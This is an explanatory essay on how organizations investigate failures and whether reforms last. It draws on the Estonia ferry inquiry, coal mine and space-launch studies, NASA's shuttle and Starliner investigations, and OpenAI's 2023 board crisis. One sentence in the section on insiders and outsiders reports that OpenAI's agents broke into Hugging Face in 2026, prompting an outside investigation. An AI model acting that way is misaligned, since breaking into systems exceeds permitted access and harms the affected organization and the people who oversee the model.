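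An inquiry's legal purpose can also affect what it finds. Under Estonian law, a marine safety investigation exists only to improve safety and must not assign blame or liability. "This commission isn't a prosecutor," the Estonia commission's first chairman, Andi Meister, said in The Independent's *‘Estonia’ inquiry says bow locks mainly to blame*. Investigators who don't need a culprit have more reason to ask why a mistake was easy to make. But the rule can also bias them toward looking for faults in the system even when one person was reckless. That is less of a worry here because there was physical evidence of such faults. Some of the steel lugs that held the visor were smaller than the designers had calculated, and the bottom lock had poor welds.

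Access to evidence has a more direct effect. Salvage crews raised the visor within two months of the sinking, so engineers could examine the broken parts. The commission made less use of the survivors. Police interviewed 134 of the 137 survivors in 1994, but the commission selected only some of them for further questions, and Roosipuu and colleagues think it should have interviewed them all. Roosipuu's team later interviewed 68 survivors and learned a good deal, but memories had changed in thirty years. One survivor who had described seeing a fire in 1994 now said that someone else had seen it.

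People also need to feel safe when they talk. In the recent interviews, three survivors said that someone had warned them not to discuss the accident, though they gave no details. Employees usually risk more, because they can lose their jobs or face prosecution. If a technician expects punishment for admitting to a skipped check, investigators may never learn that everyone skipped it because the schedule left no time for it. They would then blame whichever person they could identify. Protecting witnesses makes structural causes easier to find, but it can keep relatives from learning who did what.

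Publication lets outsiders check the reasoning and makes it harder for a sponsor to announce only the convenient findings, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In the recent interviews, about as many survivors rejected the commission's conclusions as accepted them, and almost none of those who rejected them had read the report. Besides publishing a report, Roosipuu and colleagues put their evidence on a website, held press conferences, and had survivors and journalists on site during the surveys.

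### Insiders and outsiders

Many organizations investigate themselves first, for good reasons. Staff know which alarms matter and which go off every day. They can start within hours, before logs disappear and memories fade. An engineer may also admit a mistake to a colleague who has made the same one, but not to a lawyer. GitLab's staff could trace their missing backups through a software version and a mail server's rejection rule because they ran both systems.

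Insiders are in a weaker position to investigate when the evidence points to their own leaders. The people who decide on their promotions may also decide what they can look at. NASA's foam team, for example, could not get a photograph. Insiders may also share the assumptions that hid the weakness.

An independent inquiry can question executives without risking its members' careers, and a public one may have the legal power to demand documents. The Aberfan Tribunal could publicly reject the National Coal Board's account of the disaster, which would have been very hard for a Coal Board employee to do. But such inquiries are slow. The Estonia commission took three years. Outsiders also have to learn how the work is normally done before they can recognize what was unusual.

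Outside investigators are not necessarily independent. The shipyard's experts were outsiders, but they worked for a party to the dispute. The same questions about sponsorship and access apply when a company hires a law firm, as OpenAI did with WilmerHale after its 2023 board crisis, or when a specialist evaluator investigates, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

An organization can use both kinds of inquiry by dividing the work between them. Its own staff can find and repair a broken backup within days, while outsiders spend longer examining why nobody was responsible for testing it. The outsiders will need the staff's original notes and messages, because the internal report may leave out whatever the staff thought their managers didn't want to read.

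## When crises change organizations, and how long the change lasts

An organization can leave a weakness in place even after an inquiry has correctly identified it. Researchers disagree about whether a crisis makes change easier or harder. Some expect people to be unusually willing to change how they work for a short period, while others expect people under threat to fall back on what they already know.

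### Windows for change and threat rigidity

The hopeful prediction comes from research on new technology. Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how people in three manufacturing and service organizations adapted new technology to their work. The improvements came in bursts, not gradually as earlier researchers had mostly assumed. According to *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, their article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, users explore the technology and fix unexpected problems when it arrives, but their effort drops sharply after a few months. They have regular production work to do, and they have begun to take the technology and its unsolved problems for granted.

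Later improvements also came in bursts, after users made a discovery or ran into something unexpected. A crisis is unexpected too, so it should open another window for change. If that window also closes within months, changes that people put off until things calm down may never happen. This inference goes beyond the evidence, though, since people installing new equipment don't usually fear that their employer will collapse.

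For organizations that do face such a danger, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) predicted nearly the opposite in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argued that individuals, groups and organizations all become more rigid when something endangers their vital interests. People pay attention to fewer sources of information, and fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both changes push the organization toward the response it has practiced most. For example, a company whose sales collapse may cut costs because that worked last time, even though its customers now want a different product.

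Staw and colleagues collected no new data and built their argument from existing research. Some of it was experiments on individuals under stress, which are fairly weak evidence about a corporation. They also considered that rigidity might sometimes be useful. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review of the research, finds that habitual responses can work but often do harm when the threat is large, unforeseen and new. A rare event usually has at least two of those features.

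The two predictions, rigidity and a window for change, mostly apply to different conditions. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company during layoffs, describe a threat as an event in which people expect harm to their vital interests. Rigidity is therefore most likely while the danger is still growing and money or time is running out. A window for change is more likely once the worst is over and people have some security and freedom from ordinary work. Staff at the Baltimore railroad museum had both after its roof fell in, because insurance covered salaries for a year and there were no visitors to look after.

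Training can also help. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick and Turoff (2009) recommend the methods of high-reliability organizations and crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and question one another. This training presumably works because people under pressure do what they have practiced, and these crews have practiced asking for other opinions.

Neither theory predicts how long an organizational change will last. Researchers have to follow many organizations for years to estimate that.

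### Coal mines after a fatal accident

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined whether American coal mines become safer after a disaster. According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, the federal records he used covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. After a fatal accident, the same mine was about 85 percent less likely to have another over the next two years. The effect faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent, for one year.

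Mines also seemed to learn from one another, but much less. A fatal accident at one mine reduced the chance of another at any mine in the country by about 2.5 to 3 percent. This effect was strongest three or four years after the accident, probably because regulators had tightened the rules by then, and it tapered off after that.

The 85 percent figure is less precise than it looks, because an average mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have seven or eight fatal accidents in two years, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines where someone has died are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the true numbers may be higher. Even so, the estimate depends on a fairly small number of expected accidents that did not happen. It is good evidence that risk fell, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

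The small effect on other mines could prevent more deaths in total than the large effect at the mine that had the accident. The records contain about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 3 percent reduction across the country would prevent about one a year, while an 85 percent reduction at a single average mine would prevent about one every 300 years. But it would be surprising if each accident prevented another one every year for several years. Some of the apparent effect may come from a long-term improvement in mine safety that had other causes.

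BYU News reports that Madsen could not tell from his data why the protection faded, but he suspected staff turnover, which was 37 percent a year in the industry. At that rate, if people leave at random, about 40 percent of those who were at the mine during the accident remain after two years and about 10 percent after five, which fits the timing of the fading reasonably well.

Inspectors may be another part of the explanation. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining*, found that after a death, government inspections and penalties increase and less severe accidents fall by 10 percent. If mines are safer partly because inspectors visit more often, the improvement could end when the visits do, even if no miner has left. Mines would then need continued inspections, rather than the training for new staff that they would need if the improvement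 fades because miners who remember the accident leave. In either case, the average mine would lose its extra protection more than two centuries before its next fatal accident.

### Lessons from failed launches

Space launches offer more failures to study. Madsen and Desai (2010) compared what organizations learned from failed launches with what they learned from successful ones. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, says their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about 9 percent, failed. Using logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, they found that organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

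To measure forgetting, Madsen and Desai added a depreciation rate to the model, so that experience could count for less as it aged. They estimated that after one year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, organizations would lose half the knowledge from a failure in about six years and half the knowledge from a success in about eight months. Madsen and Desai measured knowledge by the effect of past launches on later results and did not test what the engineers remembered.

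These figures are for organizations learning from their own launches, and they suggest that those organizations forget more slowly than the coal mines did. One possible reason is that launch organizations write down what they learn and build it into their equipment, for example by redesigning a valve, so the lesson remains after the engineer retires. Miners who become more cautious take that caution with them when they leave. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured forgetting differently.

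The results may also overstate how much organizations learn from failure. If a launch program closes after a bad failure, it contributes no later launches to the data, so researchers can't see whether it learned anything. *Driven to Distraction*, a more recent study, describes the evidence on learning from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting. Its explanation is that when people blame a failure on human error, it takes up so much of their attention that they have little left for other lessons. Madsen similarly recommended that mine investigators spend less effort on punishment and more on establishing what happened.

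A failure may teach more than a near miss mainly because people investigate it. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives two shuttle flights as an example. A piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow up. A major investigation came only after a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia a few months later. The Atlantis launch had already provided much of the same physical evidence, which NASA could have studied before anyone died.

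### Drug companies that learn and forget

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organizations swing between attention to safety and attention to other goals. They developed the theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies in the sample had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included drug withdrawals for safety reasons, FDA refusals to approve a drug, and new boxed warnings on drug labels.

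After a serious error of its own, a company applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing, and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from innovation to safety. Both effects weakened over time, but the published summaries give no yearly rate, so the speed of forgetting can't be compared with that at the mines.

Patents and trial articles measure what a company is working on, and only indirectly whether its drugs are safe. A company might also run more trials because the FDA demanded them. The study is therefore better evidence that priorities changed temporarily than that drugs temporarily became safer. Polidoro said that no company in the sample did equally well at safety and its other goals, and concluded that managers have to compromise between them.

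In *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Polidoro says organizations forget because the public and the media move on, and a period without serious errors makes people feel safe. New products and cost savings then seem more urgent. UT Austin News adds staff turnover, reorganization, pressure from investors and new executives. Some of these causes can act together. For example, when there have been no recent accidents, a new chief executive who never lived through the error may see a large safety department as an easy place to save money.

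Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned this cycle into a computer simulation. In their model, K is the organization's knowledge of how to avoid errors and S is its attention to safety. T<sub>e</sub> is the time it takes to learn, and T<sub>d</sub> the time it takes to forget. Knowledge grows when attention is above it and shrinks when attention is below it:

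Rate of change of K = (S − K) / T<sub>e</sub> while S is greater than K

Rate of change of K = −(K − S) / T<sub>d</sub> while K is greater than S

Suppose knowledge (K) and attention (S) both start at 40 on a scale of 100, learning takes one year and forgetting takes three. A crisis raises attention to 100 for a year, which brings knowledge up to about 78. If attention then drops back to 40, knowledge falls to about 54 after three years and 47 after five. If attention drops only to 70, knowledge never falls below 70. In the long run, knowledge depends more on the ordinary level of attention than on how high attention rose during the crisis.

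Liu and Triantis used no new data, so their simulation can show only what follows from their assumptions. In the simulation, companies that strongly emphasize safety make fewer errors and so learn less from failure. They have to stay attentive without the help of recent accidents.

### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and an official inquiry followed each loss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces what happened to the changes that followed the Challenger accident in the years before Columbia was lost.

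NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters before the shuttle flew again in September 1988. The government also stopped using the shuttle to launch private satellites, and the Air Force and intelligence agencies stopped relying on it for theirs. Both decisions removed a reason to launch more often.

The Challenger commission found that project managers felt more accountable to their own NASA centers than to the shuttle program. NASA therefore moved management of the program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington. It also appointed new directors at three centers.

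The commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority. Each human spaceflight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. This weakness was there from the day the office opened, so forgetting can't explain it.

### How the changes wore away

In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA announced that it would try to cut shuttle costs by 3 to 5 percent a year. By then some people thought the agency had overreacted to the Challenger commission and that its many layers of safety inspection were bloated. By 1994 NASA had cut the shuttle's operating costs by 21 percent. An outside review that year found most of the savings came from greater efficiency and did not significantly affect the program, so the early cuts may have done little harm.

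The cuts continued, largely for reasons unrelated to safety. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for sending Americans into space. NASA's leaders kept nearly all their plans anyway, including an expensive space station. From 1994 the White House budget office required NASA to cover the station's cost overruns from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program. Over about a decade, the shuttle budget lost roughly 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole.

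In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organization. NASA's independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." NASA had also long used two engineering teams, one from the government and one from a contractor, to check each other's work. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to warn that NASA was removing these checks to save money.

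The following year NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, moved management of the program back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, objected that this would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger. Goldin heard the argument several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned. NASA also gave a private company, United Space Alliance, much of the work to prepare shuttles for flight, including some safety inspections.

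The number of NASA headquarters employees working on the shuttle fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003. The entire shuttle workforce, including contractors, shrank from about 30,000 to 17,500 between 1993 and 2002. The director at Kennedy threatened to resign over cuts to safety staff. By 2000 NASA's leaders had accepted that they had cut too far, and they started hiring again.

The board concluded that the old practices had returned by the time of Columbia's last flight. Managers worried too little about departures from expected performance, the safety organization was "silent," and the schedule again put pressure on decisions.

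Flight results alone could not have shown that the reforms were working or that undoing them was dangerous. O'Connor defended the headquarters arrangement partly because NASA had gone ten years with it "without a mishap." But the shuttle then flew for another seven years under Johnson before it had an accident. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57. Even if every flight had carried that same risk, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row between the two losses would have been about 21 percent. The flight record also could not confirm a NASA official's 2001 testimony that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

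The staffing and budget figures are better evidence because they show what happened to particular safeguards. Garcia, O'Connor and the safety panel gave their warnings years before the Columbia accident, so hindsight can't account for them. It is harder to show that the cuts caused the accident. A headquarters office with 120 people might also have accepted foam strikes as normal, especially after so many safe landings.

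The board put much of the blame on NASA's culture. Employees still thought of the agency as the "perfect place" that had reached the moon, which made them reject outside criticism, including the Challenger commission's. New managers and a new organization chart did not change that belief. This explanation is plausible, but it is harder to check than a budget. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Diane Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter should not count as independent support for her theory of the normalization of deviance.

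Some of the changes did last. The redesigned booster joints caused no further accidents, and the foam that destroyed Columbia came from the external fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), procedures written after Challenger also allowed NASA to establish the board within two hours of losing contact with the shuttle.

### From Columbia to Starliner

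The board did not expect NASA's new caution to last. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes its view that the shuttle could not fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance." The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the next flight. The longer-term ones included an independent engineering authority to give technical decisions some protection from managers worried about cost and schedule. The board also predicted resistance inside NASA.

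The shuttle made 22 more flights without a loss before it retired in 2011. If the risk had stayed at one in 57 per flight, the chance of this would still have been about 68 percent, so it is weak evidence that the reforms made the shuttle safer.

NASA's next serious problem with a crew aboard came on Boeing's Starliner. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* describes the spacecraft's first flight with astronauts, which began on June 5, 2024, and was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. The propulsion system malfunctioned, and Starliner lost the ability to maneuver as it approached the International Space Station. NASA brought it back without its crew, and the two astronauts stayed on the station for months until another spacecraft could take them home.

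In February 2026 NASA released the findings of investigators into Boeing's Starliner test flight, who blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing and approval, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns." NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the category that contains Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that the investigation also found critical vulnerabilities in how NASA oversaw the work. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership," Scientific American reported.

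These findings are a bad sign for the reforms that followed Columbia, because the Columbia inquiry had also criticized NASA's leadership, culture and oversight of contractors. But Starliner is an imperfect test of those reforms, since it flew more than twenty years later and Boeing had built it under a different kind of program. NASA also deserves credit for bringing Starliner back without its crew when it had doubts about the spacecraft. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers had overruled engineers who were worried about the cold.

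NASA responded more slowly to Starliner's problems than to the loss of Columbia. It did not appoint the investigation team until 2025, and it gave the flight the highest mishap classification about 20 months after launch. NASA's responses to Atlantis and Columbia differed in a similar way. Nobody died on Starliner, so it was easier to treat the flight as a test with problems.

It is too early to tell whether the latest changes will last. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that Boeing expected the findings to reinforce improvements it was already making. NASA promised corrective actions, and Isaacman promised "leadership accountability." But *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* notes that he did not say what form that accountability would take.

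### Three checks for lasting change

Organizations can put a lot of work into reviewing a failure without changing much. Edmondson, in *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, describes managers who sincerely wanted to learn and whose teams spent many hours on postmortems, with no real change afterward. A useful definition of lasting change therefore has to look beyond the review and the promises that follow it. Three questions can help:

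- Is the change still in force?
- Does it still have staff and authority?
- Did it work at the next comparable event?

The changes NASA made after Challenger show why all three are necessary. The table gives their state at the time of the Columbia accident.

| Change | Still in force? | Staff and authority? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned booster joints | Yes | Part of the hardware | No further accident from a joint |
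| Program management at headquarters | No, back at Johnson since 1996 | Headquarters shuttle staff down from 120 to 12 | No longer in place to be of use |
| Headquarters safety office | Yes | Never had direct authority over the centers' safety staff | The board found the safety organization "silent" |
| Procedure for setting up an accident board | Yes | Yes, with a staff of more than 120 supporting the board | Board in place within two hours |

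To find the safety office's weakness, someone had to ask whom the safety staff at each center reported to and whether headquarters could overrule them. Checking only that the office existed would have missed it. The same questions apply to permanent reviewers such as Novo Nordisk's facilitators, who can do little if they keep their title but lose access to senior managers.

An announced reform passes none of the checks by itself. No one has had time to reverse it, and no later event has tested it. A newly promised safety office doesn't yet have staff with the power to stop a launch. Announcements also tend to come when public attention is greatest. The studies of mines and drug companies suggest that organizations try hardest then, so their behavior at that time is a poor guide to what they will do five years later.

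These checks require some judgment. An organization may drop a reform because it has found something better, in which case the check should apply to the replacement. An event is comparable only if it tests the part that the organization changed. For example, a fuel tank fault provides little evidence about a new booster joint, but it can test whether engineers can get their concerns to senior managers.

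One good result can also be luck. Suppose a reform has an even chance of working, a working reform always prevents harm, and events end well half the time without one. A good outcome at the next event then raises the probability that the reform works from 50 percent to only about 67 percent. Investigators would have more convincing evidence if they could show that the new office or procedure changed a decision.

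Organizations can learn sooner whether a reform works by running their own tests, as GitLab did for its backups. A company can also rehearse an emergency to see whether staff know who is in charge. These tests are less realistic than a crisis because people know that nothing terrible will happen if they fail. They are still better than waiting decades for another crisis, and for an AI developer whose crisis was only a year or two ago, they may provide the only evidence so far that a reform works.

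## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted for the removal were losing their seats. Enough time has passed to see which of the resulting changes are still in place. The evidence is also unusually good for a boardroom dispute, because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, and most of the people involved testified under oath.

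OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI to benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control, and its directors served the mission rather than the investors. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

### The five days

Altman learned of the decision on a video call on Friday, a few minutes before it took effect. The board's public statement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but it gave no examples (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*). The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he quit that afternoon.

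Over the weekend Altman and Brockman returned to the office to negotiate. According to Fortune (2023), Murati moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board instead appointed a third chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch.

By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to the entire staff.

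The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. The new board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora and the only member of the previous board to stay.

### Legal power and practical power

The directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the crisis for OpenAI, found that they had acted within their "broad discretion." But the company needed its staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and the board could not force either to continue.

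Microsoft's offer was a serious threat because the company already had rights to OpenAI's technology. In an interview, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them." Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella testified in May 2026 that he was referring to the technology, which Microsoft could go on developing if OpenAI collapsed. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have changed employers and continued much of the same work, which would have left the board with its charter but few employees.

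The staff letter is harder to interpret than its 97 percent support suggests. Employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that many employees also feared retaliation if they did not support him. The staff also had almost no information about why the board had acted. The letter is strong evidence that they would not accept this removal, but it does not show how they would have reacted if the board had explained it.

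Money is a poor explanation for Sutskever's original vote. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* reports that he had $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, and that the vote might have wiped out much of that. Sutskever testified that he later changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

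The gap between the board's legal and practical power had probably been widening for years. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and employees' shares rose in value with the company. Both made OpenAI more dependent on people who did not answer to the board. The bylaws stayed the same, and an ordinary board meeting would not have revealed the gap.

### A small board without a plan

Three directors had left before the crisis, and the board had not filled their seats. On a board of nine, the four directors who wanted Altman out would have needed a fifth vote, but on a board of six they had a majority. The empty seats made the removal possible, but they also left fewer people to ask what would happen afterward.

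WilmerHale found that the directors had expected removing Altman to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They acted on a shortened schedule, without a full inquiry, and did not tell important partners in advance or let Altman respond. Nadella, who got no warning, called the episode "amateur city."

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the directors too harshly. They had heard serious complaints about Altman from senior executives, including Murati, and might reasonably have expected those executives to support them. But Murati wanted Altman to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). After becoming interim chief executive, she pressed the board for a fuller justification and feared that the company was "completely blowing up."

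Directors who did not trust Altman also had an obvious reason to keep their plans secret, but that does not explain why they explained so little once the removal was public. They had a weekend to give their reasons and a long memo setting out their case, yet Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the phrase about candor. The directors may have worried about a lawsuit, or about exposing the people who had complained.

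One crisis cannot show whether the board's power was too weak or the directors used it badly. They might still have lost even if they had prepared a successor, briefed Microsoft and given the staff their evidence, but nobody has tried that approach.

Altman found signs of strength in the episode. In a message to staff that OpenAI published on his return, he wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, and that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me." The staff had shown that they could organize quickly, but five days is a short test of whether they could run the company without Altman, especially since they spent much of that time trying to get him back. By the end of September 2024, Sutskever had left and Murati was leaving. Fortune (2024) connects Murati's announcement with the company's plans to become a for-profit only in timing.

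### What the board could find out

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. That required its leaders to keep the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, complaints from senior staff and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behavior. Toner had given a similar account in a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024). She said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and that after years of this all four directors concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us."

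The former directors and other witnesses gave some specific examples:

- Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that directors "voiced extreme concern" because nobody had told them about the release.
- Toner said that Altman had not told the board about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
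- Murati claimed that Altman had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review before release, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Musk's lawyers alleged that this was false.

The directors turned to people who worked for Altman to check what he told them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the removal. At the request of other directors, Sutskever compiled a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that the memo was 52 pages long and had gone only to the independent directors. Some of the memo was secondhand, and Sutskever later said he had "learned the critical importance of firsthand knowledge," according to Slashdot's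 *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*.

At Novo Nordisk, facilitators gave senior managers a permanent second source of information about each unit. OpenAI's directors had to improvise one by relying on a few executives who were in conflict with the person they were describing.

Altman disputes the former directors' account. In court, he denied that the board had fired him for lying and attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (Local News Matters, 2026). Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and Altman said he disagreed with them. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied that he was sure there were times when he had not (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's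 accusations*).

OpenAI says that the WilmerHale review examined these claims fully and that the new board then unanimously backed Altman. It also argued that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, brought the case to damage a rival. WilmerHale found that the old board never gave Altman a chance to answer its concerns, so some of the incidents may have had explanations that the directors did not hear.

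### How much the testimony can settle

The four witnesses against Altman were Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Their accounts are only partly independent. Toner and McCauley, the two outside directors, relied partly on what Sutskever and Murati told them, but they had also dealt with Altman themselves for years.

Several witnesses also had interests in the case. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, Murati now runs an AI startup, and Altman was defending his job. The memo is better evidence than most of the testimony in one respect, because Sutskever wrote it before the removal and hindsight about the five days cannot have shaped it.

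On May 18, 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit found that he had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who had been right about Altman's removal.

The evidence is strong that the directors had stopped believing Altman, and weaker that he deliberately deceived them on any particular occasion. This difference matters less for judging the board's structure than it did in court, because directors who cannot check what their chief executive tells them have a problem whether that person is dishonest, careless or just busy.

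The role of AI safety is also disputed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence," meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. According to Toner, tensions peaked after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that was more favorable to Anthropic, a rival developer, than to OpenAI. WilmerHale nevertheless found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development.

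These accounts can be reconciled. A director might have been comfortable with releasing GPT-4 Turbo but objected to being told something false about its safety review. WilmerHale could classify that as a loss of trust, while the director could see it as a safety problem because a board cannot oversee safety with unreliable information.

No scholarly study appears to have examined the crisis as a case of organizational learning. Researchers studying the Baltimore railroad museum could ask its staff what they had learned. But most of the public evidence about OpenAI's crisis comes from lawyers who were trying to establish whether Altman was honest and whether he and the company had wronged Musk. They had little reason to ask how directors now get their information, or what the staff would do differently in another crisis.

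### Choosing a new board

Altman testified that he was angry and hurt at first and did not want to return. He agreed to return only if the old directors left and OpenAI appointed a board that was "stable" and "would work with me."

GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* reports that on November 21, 2023, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Amazon and Google, which compete with Microsoft in AI. None of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Asked why, he said that he did not think safety had been the problem and that the board needed the maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up."

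That evening Altman proposed the board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky. Altman seemed unenthusiastic too, but wrote that he would accept the arrangement to save the company. He asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?"

These messages show that Altman, the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, both influenced the choice of directors who would oversee Altman. Altman did not get everything he wanted. He gave up his own seat and accepted Summers reluctantly, and D'Angelo had voted to remove him. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

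In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat and the board added three members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the November messages. Campbell testified to worrying that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

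### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 but published only a summary. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters the review found that the old board had acted in good faith.

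The summary is more balanced than critics of a company-sponsored review might expect. It confirms that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, but also says that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Neither finding settles the dispute, because the directors' reasons could have been mistaken, and conduct may justify a dismissal without requiring one. The summary does not describe any of the conduct that caused the loss of trust.

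The directors who sponsored the review had the advantage of having played no part in Altman's removal. But they owed their seats to the deal that brought him back, and a severe finding would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected the result, because they cannot compare the summary with the evidence. Altman has said that the new directors heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputes this.

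Publishing the full findings might have embarrassed witnesses who spoke in confidence, but it would also have given future directors and employees a detailed account to learn from. Without it, the public's main source on the removal became a competitor's lawsuit.

### The other reforms

After the review, the board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses one weakness by letting staff report problems without going through Altman or putting their names on a memo.

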